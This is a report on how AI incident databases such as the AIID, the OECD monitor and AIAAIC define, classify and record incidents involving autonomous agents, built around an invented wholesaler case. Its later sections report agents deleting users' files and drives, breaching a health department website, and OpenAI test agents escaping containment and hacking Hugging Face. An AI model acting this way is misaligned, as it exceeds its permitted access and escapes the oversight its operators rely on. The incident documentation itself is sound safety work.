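# How AI incident databases classify and record incidents involving autonomous agents

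## What an incident database records and why agents are hard to record

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Engineers, regulators and researchers use these databases to learn from failures elsewhere and to see which kinds recur.

The idea of an incident database comes from older industries. Aviation authorities have long archived accidents and incidents in shared databases, and according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, this practice is partly why deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The International Civil Aviation Organization publishes standard labels, *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), so that analysts can group and count events. In computer security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each known software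 flaw one identifier that companies, researchers and governments can all use. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, name that programme as an inspiration for their work.

People who compile AI incident records mostly start from a news story, a court filing or a company's disclosure. If the event is already on file, they attach the source to the existing record as further evidence. Otherwise, they open a new record, write a title and a short summary, and fill in a set of fields, each of which takes a defined kind of value, such as a date, a country or a developer's name. Some databases also add labels from a taxonomy, which is a set of categories, such as types of harm or causes of failure, with rules for applying them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) strictly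 separates the source, which is evidence, from the record, which is the editors' own account of the event and includes a summary of about 500 characters. The editors do not rule on whether every allegation is true.

Three public databases cover AI incidents of every kind. Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, and human editors review them. The total had reached 6,173 reports when McGregor (2026) presented *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* in May. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses language models to pick out events from the news, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository began in June 2019 as a private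 project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and is now an open collection that people compile by hand.

### Three definitions of an incident

AI databases use the word "incident" more broadly than aviation does. In aviation, an incident is less serious than an accident. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns a crew member. McGregor, who directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, recalls that "accident" and "failure" left out intended harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" did not sound like events, and "crash" and "recall" were too specific. "Incident" avoided these problems, so it now covers a fraudster's cloned voice as well as a malfunctioning robot.

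For the AI Incident Database (AIID), an event is an incident if an AI system is implicated in it and someone alleges that it harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. To decide whether a system is implicated, Atherton and McGregor have editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An event is a near harm only if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and something outside the system stopped it. The event counts if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The AIID records a danger that has not yet produced an event separately, as an "issue". One example is a report that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software, a weakness nobody had yet exploited.

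The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm: harm to health; to the running of critical infrastructure; to human and other legally protected rights; or to property, communities or the environment. If such an event could plausibly lead to harm of these kinds but has not, it is a hazard. The OECD therefore classifies a near miss, an event that almost caused harm, as a hazard, while the AIID classifies it as an incident.

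AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The event must also amount to a crisis, an emergency, a loss or some kind of disruption, and it counts even if the harm is only possible.

| Database | Event that caused harm | Near miss | Danger with no event yet |
|---|---|---|---|
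| AIID | Incident | Incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Issue |
| OECD monitor | Incident | Hazard | Hazard, if harm is plausible |
| AIAAIC | Incident, if sudden and public | Incident, if sudden and public | Outside the definition of an incident |

Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AIID would align its "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". Even then, near misses would count as incidents in one database but not the other, and the AIID's October 2026 guide still uses the term "issue". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025, while laws such as the EU's AI Act define only a narrower class of "serious incident". Totals from the three databases are therefore not directly comparable, and the databases also gather cases differently.

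### An agent that does its damage slowly

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by acting through tools, accounts or code, and takes some steps without a person approving each one. By this definition, a system that opens a mailbox, picks the recipients and sends a message is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts an email for someone to send is not. Atherton and McGregor tell the AIID's editors to apply the tag for "AI agent systems" when there is evidence of consequential, multi-step action. Neither access to tools nor a vendor's use of the word "agent" is enough.

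In an invented case, a wholesaler lets an agent maintain its supplier records. The agent reads invoices as they arrive and edits the accounting software through its own account, and nobody approves the individual edits. On 3 March, one group of suppliers switches to a new invoice layout. The agent misreads it and starts entering about a dozen slightly excessive discounts each working day. No single error costs a supplier more than $50. On 14 April, a supplier complains, and a bookkeeper finds about 400 wrong entries and $9,000 in underpayments.

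The case fits the OECD's definition of an incident fairly easily, because the definition covers a "series of events" and Perset and Aranda count financial harm as harm to property. It is harder to decide how many incidents occurred. Every underpayment is a small harm to property, so someone reading the definition literally could count 400 incidents, although it is more sensible to count one. Perset and Aranda expect that small incidents can add up to a serious one, but someone first has to recognize that they are related. Sidhu and colleagues' open problems include how to decide when an incident begins and ends, and whether to count a recurring failure once or many times.

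The AIID would probably accept the case as one record. Under its guide, editors can record a "traceable episode" as well as a single event. They date an ongoing episode from the first harm and avoid opening a record for every transaction. A single $20 underpayment, though, would look like the ordinary friction that the guide excludes, so the episode qualifies only after someone has added up the errors.

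AIAAIC's wording fits the slow case worst, because nothing "sudden" happened on 3 March or on any working day after it except the discovery. A generous editor would probably apply "sudden" to the way the news broke, but a strict reading would exclude the case. AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, is more flexible because submitters can give the date when the event happened or escalated. A submitter could use the date of the complaint, but that date would not reflect the six weeks before it.

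None of the three databases would include the case if the wholesaler paid its suppliers back and nobody outside wrote about it. The AIID and the OECD would have no source for it, and AIAAIC's definition would exclude it because the event has to become public.

If the bookkeeper had noticed the wrong discounts before any payment went out, the OECD would classify the event as a hazard. The AIID's classification would depend on whether the bookkeeper counts as outside the system. Its guide requires an independent intervention for near harm, but its description of an AI system can include human operators and workflows. A bookkeeper who happened to open the file seems independent, while one whose job was to review the agent's edits seems more like a built-in safeguard. This case is likely to be common because many agents run under some form of human review.

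AI systems caused slow harm before agents existed. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. Agents add a further difficulty because their wrong actions can look like routine work by an authorised account, so the people around them may have no reason to check.

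### Facts in fields and facts in prose

Suppose the summary in the record of the wholesaler's case includes this sentence: "The agent had entered wrong discounts for about six weeks before a supplier complained." A reader learns how long the problem went unnoticed, but an analyst who wants the typical delay across all agent incidents would have to read every summary. If records instead have a field for the date of detection (14 April in this case), the analyst can sort by it, subtract another date from it and count the records that lack it.

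In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) build this distinction into a form with 29 criteria. Some criteria take a yes or no, some a choice from a list, and some open text. Perset and colleagues favour predefined answers where reports need to be consistent and comparable.

The difference between a field and a summary matters most when a fact is missing. If a field offers "unknown" as a value, choosing it shows that somebody considered the question. If a summary leaves out the delay, readers can't tell whether nobody knows it, the editor never looked for it, or the editor cut it to save space. Optional fields weaken this advantage, since a blank is nearly as ambiguous as an omission from a summary. Only seven of the 29 criteria in the OECD framework are mandatory, and they don't include the date of first occurrence or the system's autonomy.

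Language models can now extract dates and causes from thousands of summaries with little effort, so it matters less whether a database records these facts in prose or in separate fields. But the models cannot recover what the source's author left out, and somebody still has to decide what counts as, say, detection. People disagree about such decisions even when they have written rules. Paeth and colleagues report that repeatedly refining definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators on one AIID taxonomy but did not remove it. Fields also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

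### What a usable field would hold

Much of what others can learn from an incident involving an agent depends on how long the incident went unnoticed, what chain of causes led to it, and how far the agent was acting on its own.

**Time to detection** is how long a responsible person took to learn of the agent's action. An agent that goes wrong can go on acting, so the delay often determines how much damage it does. A usable record needs two dates, one for the first wrong action and one for its discovery. In the wholesaler's case, they are 42 days apart. Databases commonly hold a single incident date, which may not be the date of the action. Under the AIID's rules, an editor who cannot establish when the event happened may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the article itself. Each date should also be marked as known, estimated or unknown. A note of who or what raised the alarm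 would help too. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services.

**The causal chain** is the sequence of conditions, decisions and actions that led to the harm. For the wholesaler, it runs from the new invoice layout, through the agent's misreading and the firm's decision to let the agent edit records without approval, to the lack of any check on outgoing payments. A usable field would list these steps in order, each with the person or system responsible. A single label such as "human error" or "model failure" covers only one step. Perset and colleagues improve on this by letting a reporter tick several kinds of connection, including direct cause, contributing factor and overreliance, but the reporter still has to describe the order of events in open text.

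Causes are also harder to establish than dates. Paeth and colleagues stress that a causal claim depends on what would have happened otherwise, and that the evidence for it may be permanently lost. Their remedy is to record the uncertainty, as one of the AIID's optional taxonomies does by marking each label "known" or "potential". Every step in an agent's causal chain needs a similar mark, because most of the evidence is in logs of the agent's actions and permissions, which outsiders rarely see.

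**The autonomy level** is a graded label for how far the system acted without human approval or oversight during the event. The OECD framework has a four-level scale. At the lowest level, the system only supports a human and takes no action itself. At the other three, it acts with a human "in the loop", who approves the action; "on the loop", who watches and can step in; or "out of the loop". However, the criterion records the system's *maximum* level, and the same agent can run with every edit approved in one office and none approved in another. A usable field would give the level at the time of the harmful action. It would also need a rule for supervision that was required but never happened. Otherwise, if the wholesaler's bookkeeper was supposed to review the edits each week but never did, one database editor might record "on the loop" and another "out of the loop". A tag for "AI agent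 systems" can't replace this field because it doesn't show whether a person approved the harmful action.

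## The AI Incident Database: editors, tags and optional taxonomies

Suppose a trade magazine reports on the wholesaler's agent in May, and a reader sends the article to the AIID. According to Atherton and McGregor, editors deal with the source before the record. The reader or an editor enters the article's address, title, author, publication date and full text, marks it as an incident or an issue, and can propose a date for the event. The form can fetch the text automatically, but editors treat the result as a draft and check it against the page.

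An editor then looks for an existing record of the same event by searching for company names, systems, places, alternative spellings and distinctive phrases. If nothing matches, the editor asks five questions. Was there a specific event? Is there an identifiable AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model? Did the system help cause the harm? Did someone suffer, or nearly suffer, more than an ordinary inconvenience? Does at least one source support the essential facts? The wholesaler's case passes if the magazine reports the underpayments and makes clear that the agent entered the wrong discounts. The editor can then open a new incident with its own number, the incident ID.

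The editors write the title and description themselves. A title that follows the guide's pattern might be "Wholesaler's AI Agent Reportedly Entered Incorrect Discounts, Underpaying Suppliers by $9,000". The editors can drop "reportedly" once the company admits the event or a court or regulator makes a finding. The incident date would be that of the first underpayment, on or soon after 3 March.

Later documents rarely lead to a new record. If a supplier sues in August, the complaint becomes another report on the same incident. If the wholesaler refunds the money or suspends the agent, the editors can attach that as an "incident response". If a second company has the same trouble, its case can become a "variant" of the first, but normally only if the same system failed for similar reasons and did similar harm. If nobody knows which system one of the companies was running, a looser "related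 incident" link is usually safer.

The finished record has these parts:

| Part of the record | What it holds | When editors fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The event and the harm, in the past tense | Always |
| Description | One neutral paragraph | Always |
| Incident date | A single date | Always, with fallbacks if the date of the event is unknown |
| Linked reports | The sources, with their full text | Always at least one |
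| Harmed or nearly harmed parties | A class of people or institutions, sometimes a named person | Always, since an incident needs an affected party |
| Developer and deployer | Who built the system and who used it | When a source supports a name or a role |
| Implicated systems | The product or model and its general class | When the evidence supports it |
| Editor's note | Reasons for an unusual choice, or later developments | Optional |
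| Responses, variants and related incidents | Links to what followed and to similar events | When they exist |
| Taxonomy labels | Classifications by outside contributors | Optional |

The entity and system fields draw on one shared list of names, so a name's role depends on the field it is in. When they can, editors pair a specific name with a reusable class, such as "Sullivan & Cromwell" with "law firms". They must not infer a developer from market share or from the style of an output. A record can therefore leave out the company that developed an agent's underlying model, even when most readers could guess it.

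The tag for agents, "AI agent systems", belongs under implicated systems, but the AI Incident Database's entry on the coding platform Replit also lists it among the developers and deployers, alongside "vibe coding platform" and "Enterprise AI systems". Atherton and McGregor give high priority to cleaning up such misplaced tags. But they don't require editors to research missing system tags whenever they edit an older record, so a search for the agent tag probably finds recent cases more reliably than early ones.

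### Where editors get stuck

Paeth and colleagues drew on more than 750 incidents to describe why records are hard to write. Sometimes the timing of an incident is unclear, as in the Dutch benefits scandal. They also describe the problem of repetition, where the same system fails many people in nearly the same way, and cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports on such crashes often lack the technical details an editor would need to tell one failure from another. Similarly, a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it rarely makes things up.

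The AIID uses the "variant" label for repeated incidents, but applying it depends on knowing that two events involved the same system. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its brand name. Two customers can also run the same version of an agent with different instructions and permissions. If one wholesaler's agent can edit accounts and another's can only propose edits, it isn't obvious that failures at both companies involve the same system.

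Paeth and colleagues found that press coverage of long disinformation campaigns often merges separate events into one narrative and leaves out the details editors would need to record each one separately. The current guide lets editors keep one record for a whole campaign and another for an event within it, if each is useful on its own and the sources support both. This helps readers find cases, but anyone counting incidents has to check for overlapping records.

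Some harms are visible only in aggregate. The AIID lists an incident in which YouTube reportedly recommended content about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any single viewer was harmed, but the editors included the case because of the danger to society.

Compulsory reporting would not fully solve the remaining problem of missing facts. A developer may not know how a customer has configured a system, and logs can be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the AIID's core editing method does not explicitly address this uncertainty, and they rely on the taxonomies to do so.

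### Three sets of labels

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* contains three taxonomies. Outside people and organisations contribute them and remain responsible for them. All are optional additions to the incident record, and an incident can have labels from one, several or none.

**CSETv1**, developed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, focuses mainly on harm. Two annotators classify each incident independently, others review the labels, and the team checks a random selection again for quality, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. The taxonomy's definition of AI harm has four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Many incidents in the database do not meet this definition. In the information and communication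 sector, 59 of the 82 labelled incidents did.

The field list in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* is long. It includes the following:

- **Time and place:** the year, month and day on which the incident first occurred, whether the date is an estimate, and the location.
- **Setting:** the sector, any critical infrastructure affected, and whether the system was in a test or in ordinary use.
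- **Harm:** deaths, injuries, other tangible harm such as loss or damage, and intangible harm such as a violation of civil rights or unequal treatment of a protected group.
- **System:** a description of the AI, its inputs, methods and task, and whether it was interacting with another AI.
- **Cause:** whether the technology has a direct and clear link to the outcome ("yes", "no" or "maybe"), and whether someone built or deployed it to do harm.
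- **Autonomy:** one of three levels.

The autonomy levels are numbered from most to least autonomous. At Autonomy1, the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight. At Autonomy2, it acts independently, but a person can override it in real time. At Autonomy3, it only provides information or suggestions, and a person actively chooses to proceed.

Annotators record the autonomy level at the time of the incident, which is more useful than the maximum level in the OECD's reporting framework. The wholesaler's agent would be classified as Autonomy1 even if the bookkeeper reviewed the edits every Friday, because a weekly review is not real-time oversight.

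The two AIID pages define Autonomy2 slightly differently. In the charts, a human "actively observes" the system, while in the field list a human "can observe" it. If a supervisor had a live view of the agent but never opened it, the first wording points to Autonomy1 and the second to Autonomy2. Incidents with mixed supervision are also hard to classify. For example, a coding agent might get a person's approval for its plan and then run 200 commands alone. That fits Autonomy3 at the start and Autonomy1 afterwards, so the annotators would need to decide which step caused the harm.

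The larger limitation is that CSET has stopped labelling incidents. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSETv1 labels in the AIID in 2024, while CSET applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 between June 2022 and June 2024, according to its repository (CSET, 2023). It then discontinued the work, so any autonomy label on an agent incident from 2025 or 2026 would have to come from someone else.

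**GMF** (Goals, Methods, and Failures) covers technical causes. Annotators label the system's purpose, such as face recognition; the technology inside it, such as a transformer; and the technical failure that led to the harm, such as "concept drift". They mark each label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, they can also explain their reasoning and attach passages from the news report that support a label.

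In the wholesaler's case, an annotator could mark invoice processing as a known goal, quoting the magazine. The annotator could reasonably list "generalization failure" as a potential cause, since the trouble began when the invoices changed, but would find it hard to upgrade that to "known" without the agent's logs. The firm's decision to let the agent edit accounts without approval has no obvious place in GMF, which covers technical failures. Paeth and colleagues note that the AIID also includes harm without any technical failure, such as harm from deepfakes that work as their makers intend. In 2024, contributors were still discussing how GMF should treat non-technical causes.

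Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels in 2024. Generalization failure was the most common known failure, with 68 incidents. The labelled incidents leaned towards an older generation of AI. The most common known goals were autonomous driving (37 incidents) and face recognition (24), and the most common known technology was visual object detection (74).

**The MIT taxonomy** comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks described in earlier research. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines three causal fields. "Entity" records whether the main cause was AI, human or other. "Intent" records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" records whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Two more fields place the incident in one of seven risk domains and in a narrower subdomain.

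"Timing" refers to a stage in the system's life, not to when someone noticed the problem. An agent that somebody stopped after a minute and one that ran unnoticed for six weeks would both be "post-deployment". Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels in the AIID, 958 (97%) have that value, so the field does little to distinguish incidents, whether or not they involve agents.

"Entity" is more informative, but it allows only one value per incident. The definition assigns harm from an AI system's own decisions or actions to "AI" and harm from people's improper use of a system to "human". The wholesaler's case involves both. The domains are also coarse for agents. Of the 261 incidents in Domain 7, which covers system safety, failures and limitations, 253 are in a single subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness". The wholesaler's incident would probably be classified there, and so might one in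 which a program misread the same invoices while a clerk approved every entry.

### Labels from a language model

The MIT labels are the only ones a language model assigns. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes running the first version of the tool on the full AIID dataset. For each incident, the tool called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice. In the first call, the model summarised the reports, identified the harms and chose the domain, subdomain and causal labels. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm from a structured list rather than the original articles, because commentary in the articles had contributed to errors. The tool stored a short justification for every decision so that a person could trace mistakes.

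The results feed the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a separate website with public charts. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and a company called Arcola AI runs the classification. Sidhu and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody had applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the full database. This is consistent with the tracker's figure if they meant the labels inside the AIID, which cover only 988 incidents. Totals under the same taxonomy may therefore differ between the AIID's downloadable labels and the tracker's charts.

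In addition to the MIT taxonomy, the tracker has a severity scale that covers 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes the scale. Ten of the 13 categories derive from CSET's work. The scale does not include the autonomy levels.

In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and that a few were much further off. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more careful pilot. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then settled their differences to produce consensus labels. The team compared eight language models' labels with that consensus, using the two reviewers' initial agreement as a baseline.

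The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models matched or beat the human baseline for severity, risk domain and cause, but four of the eight agreed with the consensus on the EU risk levels less than chance would predict. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five classifications. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, against 69% for the weakest.

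Every model comfortably beat the baseline on the causal labels, which is encouraging, but the test used only ten incidents, so one changed domain label moves the score by ten percentage points. The team also refined its instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final score, and plans to hold some cases back next time. The baseline is also lenient, because either reviewer would probably agree with the consensus more often than with the other reviewer. A model that only matches the baseline could therefore still be less accurate than both reviewers.

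*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a separate pipeline in which a language model classifies each incident as relevant or irrelevant to one monitoring question. On injuries from autonomous vehicles, the model's average agreement with human raters was 0.69, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.56. On chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. The tests used only a handful of raters, and one suspiciously perfect match may mean that a rater had seen the model's answers. Still, both tests suggest that a language model can apply a clear category to an incident report about as consistently as people do. Neither test measured how well a model can classify incidents by human oversight or by the delay before discovery.

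### Is it better to have several taxonomies?

The AIID hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues largely defend this arrangement, arguing that taxonomies can coexist because they are used to answer different questions. CSETv1, for example, sorts incidents by harm, and GMF sorts them by technical cause. Sidhu and colleagues think competing definitions of an incident, however, will eventually need to be reconciled because legal duties depend on them.

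The second argument is stronger. If one person labels the harm and another labels the cause, a researcher can use both labels. But if they disagree about the same question, such as whether the wholesaler or its agent was the main cause, another taxonomy doesn't help much. Publishing both answers under one taxonomy would be more useful. CSET comes closer to this by having two people label each incident.

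In 2024, at most 188 of the AIID's more than 750 incidents, or about a quarter, could have had both CSETv1 and GMF labels. For the rest, nobody could use the labels to check whether unsupervised systems fail for different reasons than supervised ones. Having several taxonomies would cause few problems if each covered every incident. Mylius told TIME that the lack of a comprehensive structure makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets".

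The AI Incident Database's organisers have tried to limit the problem through their *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), which favours new taxonomies that already cover the applicable incidents and whose authors will maintain them and keep labelling. Ideally, a new taxonomy should also map onto the existing ones. These are preferences, and they apply only to new proposals. CSETv1 would do poorly on maintenance if CSET submitted it today.

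Language models make filling the gaps much less work. One of Mylius's stated reasons for automating the work is that a model can relabel old incidents under a new scheme so that researchers can compare them. Someone could have a model assign CSETv1's autonomy levels to all 1,600 incidents, then check a sample by hand. The labels would still lack any information the news reports left out.

An appeal to reasonable disagreement also works better for some fields than for others. People can reasonably disagree about how severe a harm was or what mainly caused it, but much less about when the wholesaler's bookkeeper found the errors or whether anyone had approved the edits. The AIID already treats the incident date as a basic fact, with rules for uncertain cases. It could treat the discovery date and human approval the same way and leave harms and causes to the taxonomies. This would take editors'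 time, and "unknown" would be a common answer. Atherton and McGregor discourage "unknown" tags for people and companies because they convey little, but for a discovery date "unknown" is more useful than a blank.

### Delay, causes and autonomy in an agent's record

The AIID has no field for time to detection, although Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the incident, discovery, publication and response dates can be months or years apart. An editor can mention the detection delay in the description or the optional note, but the guide's template for such a note covers a different delay, between the event and the creation of the record.

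An attached response can help a little. If the record shows that the wholesaler suspended its agent on 15 April, somebody must have known about the problem by then. An end date would also narrow the range. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), a comparison of incident databases, listed both a beginning and an ending date among the AIID's fields, but CSETv1 has only the date of first occurrence.

The AIID and its taxonomies record the **causal chain** only in fragments. Every record implies a causal claim, because the AIID tests whether a system is implicated. CSETv1 adds a "yes", "no" or "maybe", GMF adds technical failures with a degree of confidence, and the MIT taxonomy names one main cause. None of them puts the steps in order or has a field for who gave an agent its permissions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which presents a catalogue specifically for agents, marks the MIT tracker's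 fields on how an agent failed as "not explicit", meaning the tracker's core fields do not require this information. The AIID keeps the full text of its sources, so a researcher can reconstruct as much of the chain as the journalists or investigators reported.

CSETv1 had a dedicated field for autonomy, but CSET stopped filling it in before the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026. Autonomy is now recorded only through the "AI agent systems" tag and in the editors' prose. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to describe the authority that an agent exercised, such as deleting files, sending messages or initiating transactions, but not to say whether anyone approved its actions. To find out how many agents acted without approval, a researcher would have to read the reports behind every tagged incident.

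## The OECD monitor: incidents classified from news by language models

Editors at the AIID read the reports about an incident and write its record. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) uses language models for this work, so it processes far more news. As of 2 December 2026, it listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards.

### From news story to record

AIM gets its material from Event Registry, a news platform that groups articles about the same happening and calls each group an "event". The OECD describes the steps on its methodology page:

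1. AIM retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, such as machine learning or facial recognition. There are about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models classify each article in the same way, this time from the article itself. The event takes whichever label is most common among its articles. If GPT-4o called an event an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, it becomes a hazard. If no article is an incident or a hazard, AIM drops the event.
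4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other metadata from the top three articles. These come from different outlets, and AIM ranks them by each outlet's standing in its own country.
5. AIM checks whether it already has the event. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing summaries with the highest cosine similarity to the new one. This measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point the same way. o3-mini then decides whether the new event belongs with any of the ten. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new record.

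Suppose three newspapers report on the wholesaler's agent. If they call it an AI agent, AIM will probably retrieve the event and label it an incident, because suppliers lost money. If they call it accounting software, the story may never get an AI tag. If two of the three articles are mostly about what such agents might do at other firms, AIM could classify the underpayments as a hazard.

The OECD named the same three models in September 2025, and its methodology page still named them in December 2026, by which time AIM's records mentioned GPT-6. The page omits two categories that appear in AIM's published reasons for its labels, "Complementary Information" (updates on past events) and "Beneficial Use". It is therefore out of date in at least one respect, and the OECD may also have replaced the models without updating it.

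The page also gives two figures for AIM's daily output, "around 10" and "on average 30". The higher one fits recent growth. AIM held about 18,935 records on 12 November 2026, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and 19,438 on 28 November, according to the OECD's listing for that day. The December total is 598 higher than the 12 November count, an increase of about 30 records a day over 20 days. Some of the increase could come from older records, because the OECD is still reclassifying those that AIM processed with traditional machine learning before November 2024.

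The figures for AIM's input also conflict. At the monitor's launch, the OECD cited 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day. According to the methodology page, Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day.

### The fields in a public record

Most of AIM's fields describe who suffered what kind of harm, and where:

| Field | Example | Use for the three questions |
|---|---|---|
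| Date | 20 July 2026 | Time to detection, but only with a second date |
| Country | Australia | None |
| AI principles | "Accountability" | None directly |
| Industries | "Digital security" | None |
| Affected stakeholders | "Business" | None |
| Harm types | "Economic/Property" | None |
| Severity (some records) | "AI incident" | None |
| Business function (some records) | "Research and development" | Causal chain, but only the setting |
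| AI system task (most records) | "Goal-driven organisation" | Autonomy, weakly |
| Autonomy level (some records) | "High-action autonomy (human-out-of-the-loop)" | Autonomy |

The severity field, where it appears, repeats the label "AI incident" or "AI hazard" and doesn't grade the harm.

The task field is a poor way to find incidents involving agents. o3-mini assigned "Goal-driven organisation" to several records about rogue agents, but also to one about the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), about a coding tool that wiped a photographer's drive, has only the label "Content generation".

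Autonomy level would be the most useful field for agents if AIM filled it in reliably. On 12 November, 8 of the 20 newest records had one, on the same four-level scale as the OECD's reporting framework. One was a sensible "high-action" label for an OpenAI agent that had breached an Australian health department website, but others are doubtful. When Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit, AIM chose "low-action autonomy (human-in-the-loop)", although nothing in the record suggests that the professor approved the deletion. AIM gave the same label to a case in which an employee uploaded 189 people's photos to ChatGPT, although the harmful action was entirely the employee's.

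By 2 December, none of the 20 newest records showed an autonomy level. The methodology page doesn't mention the field, so outsiders can't tell whether the OECD was testing it, withdrew it or stopped displaying it.

AIM has no field for causes, but every record includes a paragraph explaining its label, which sometimes covers part of the causal chain. In the Antigravity record, this paragraph explains that the tool turned a request to delete a folder into a command to wipe the drive, without asking the user. Some records, including the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), also have a heading for matching entries in other databases. Those entries could supply details that AIM lacks.

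A record's date tends to follow the news coverage, so it can mislead anyone who wants to measure a delay. The Australian breach happened in June, but its record is dated 10 November, when the prime minister's plan for an AI regulator put the breach in the news.

### One break-in, at least twelve records

AIM runs once a day on events that are one to four days old and keeps adding articles to a record for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". o3-mini writes the summary and metadata when AIM adds the event, and the published method doesn't provide for rewriting them when new facts emerge. This works better for a car crash than for a break-in by an agent, because it can take weeks to establish who was running the agent and what it did.

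In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). These AIM records followed:

- **20 July:** The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) covers the breach but doesn't name whoever was running the agent.
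- **21 July:** OpenAI said that its models were responsible, as Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported. AIM created a new record, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).
- **25 July:** The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and adds that OpenAI failed to notice it for days.
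- **26 July:** The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) puts the attack on 22 July, six days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.
- **28 July:** AIM created two records. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) identifies one further victim, while the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) counts four other platforms.
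- **31 July:** The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covers OpenAI's wider investigation.
- **6 August:** The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) adds an important part of the causal chain. For months, the agents had been sharing vulnerabilities and hacking techniques on an internal message board.

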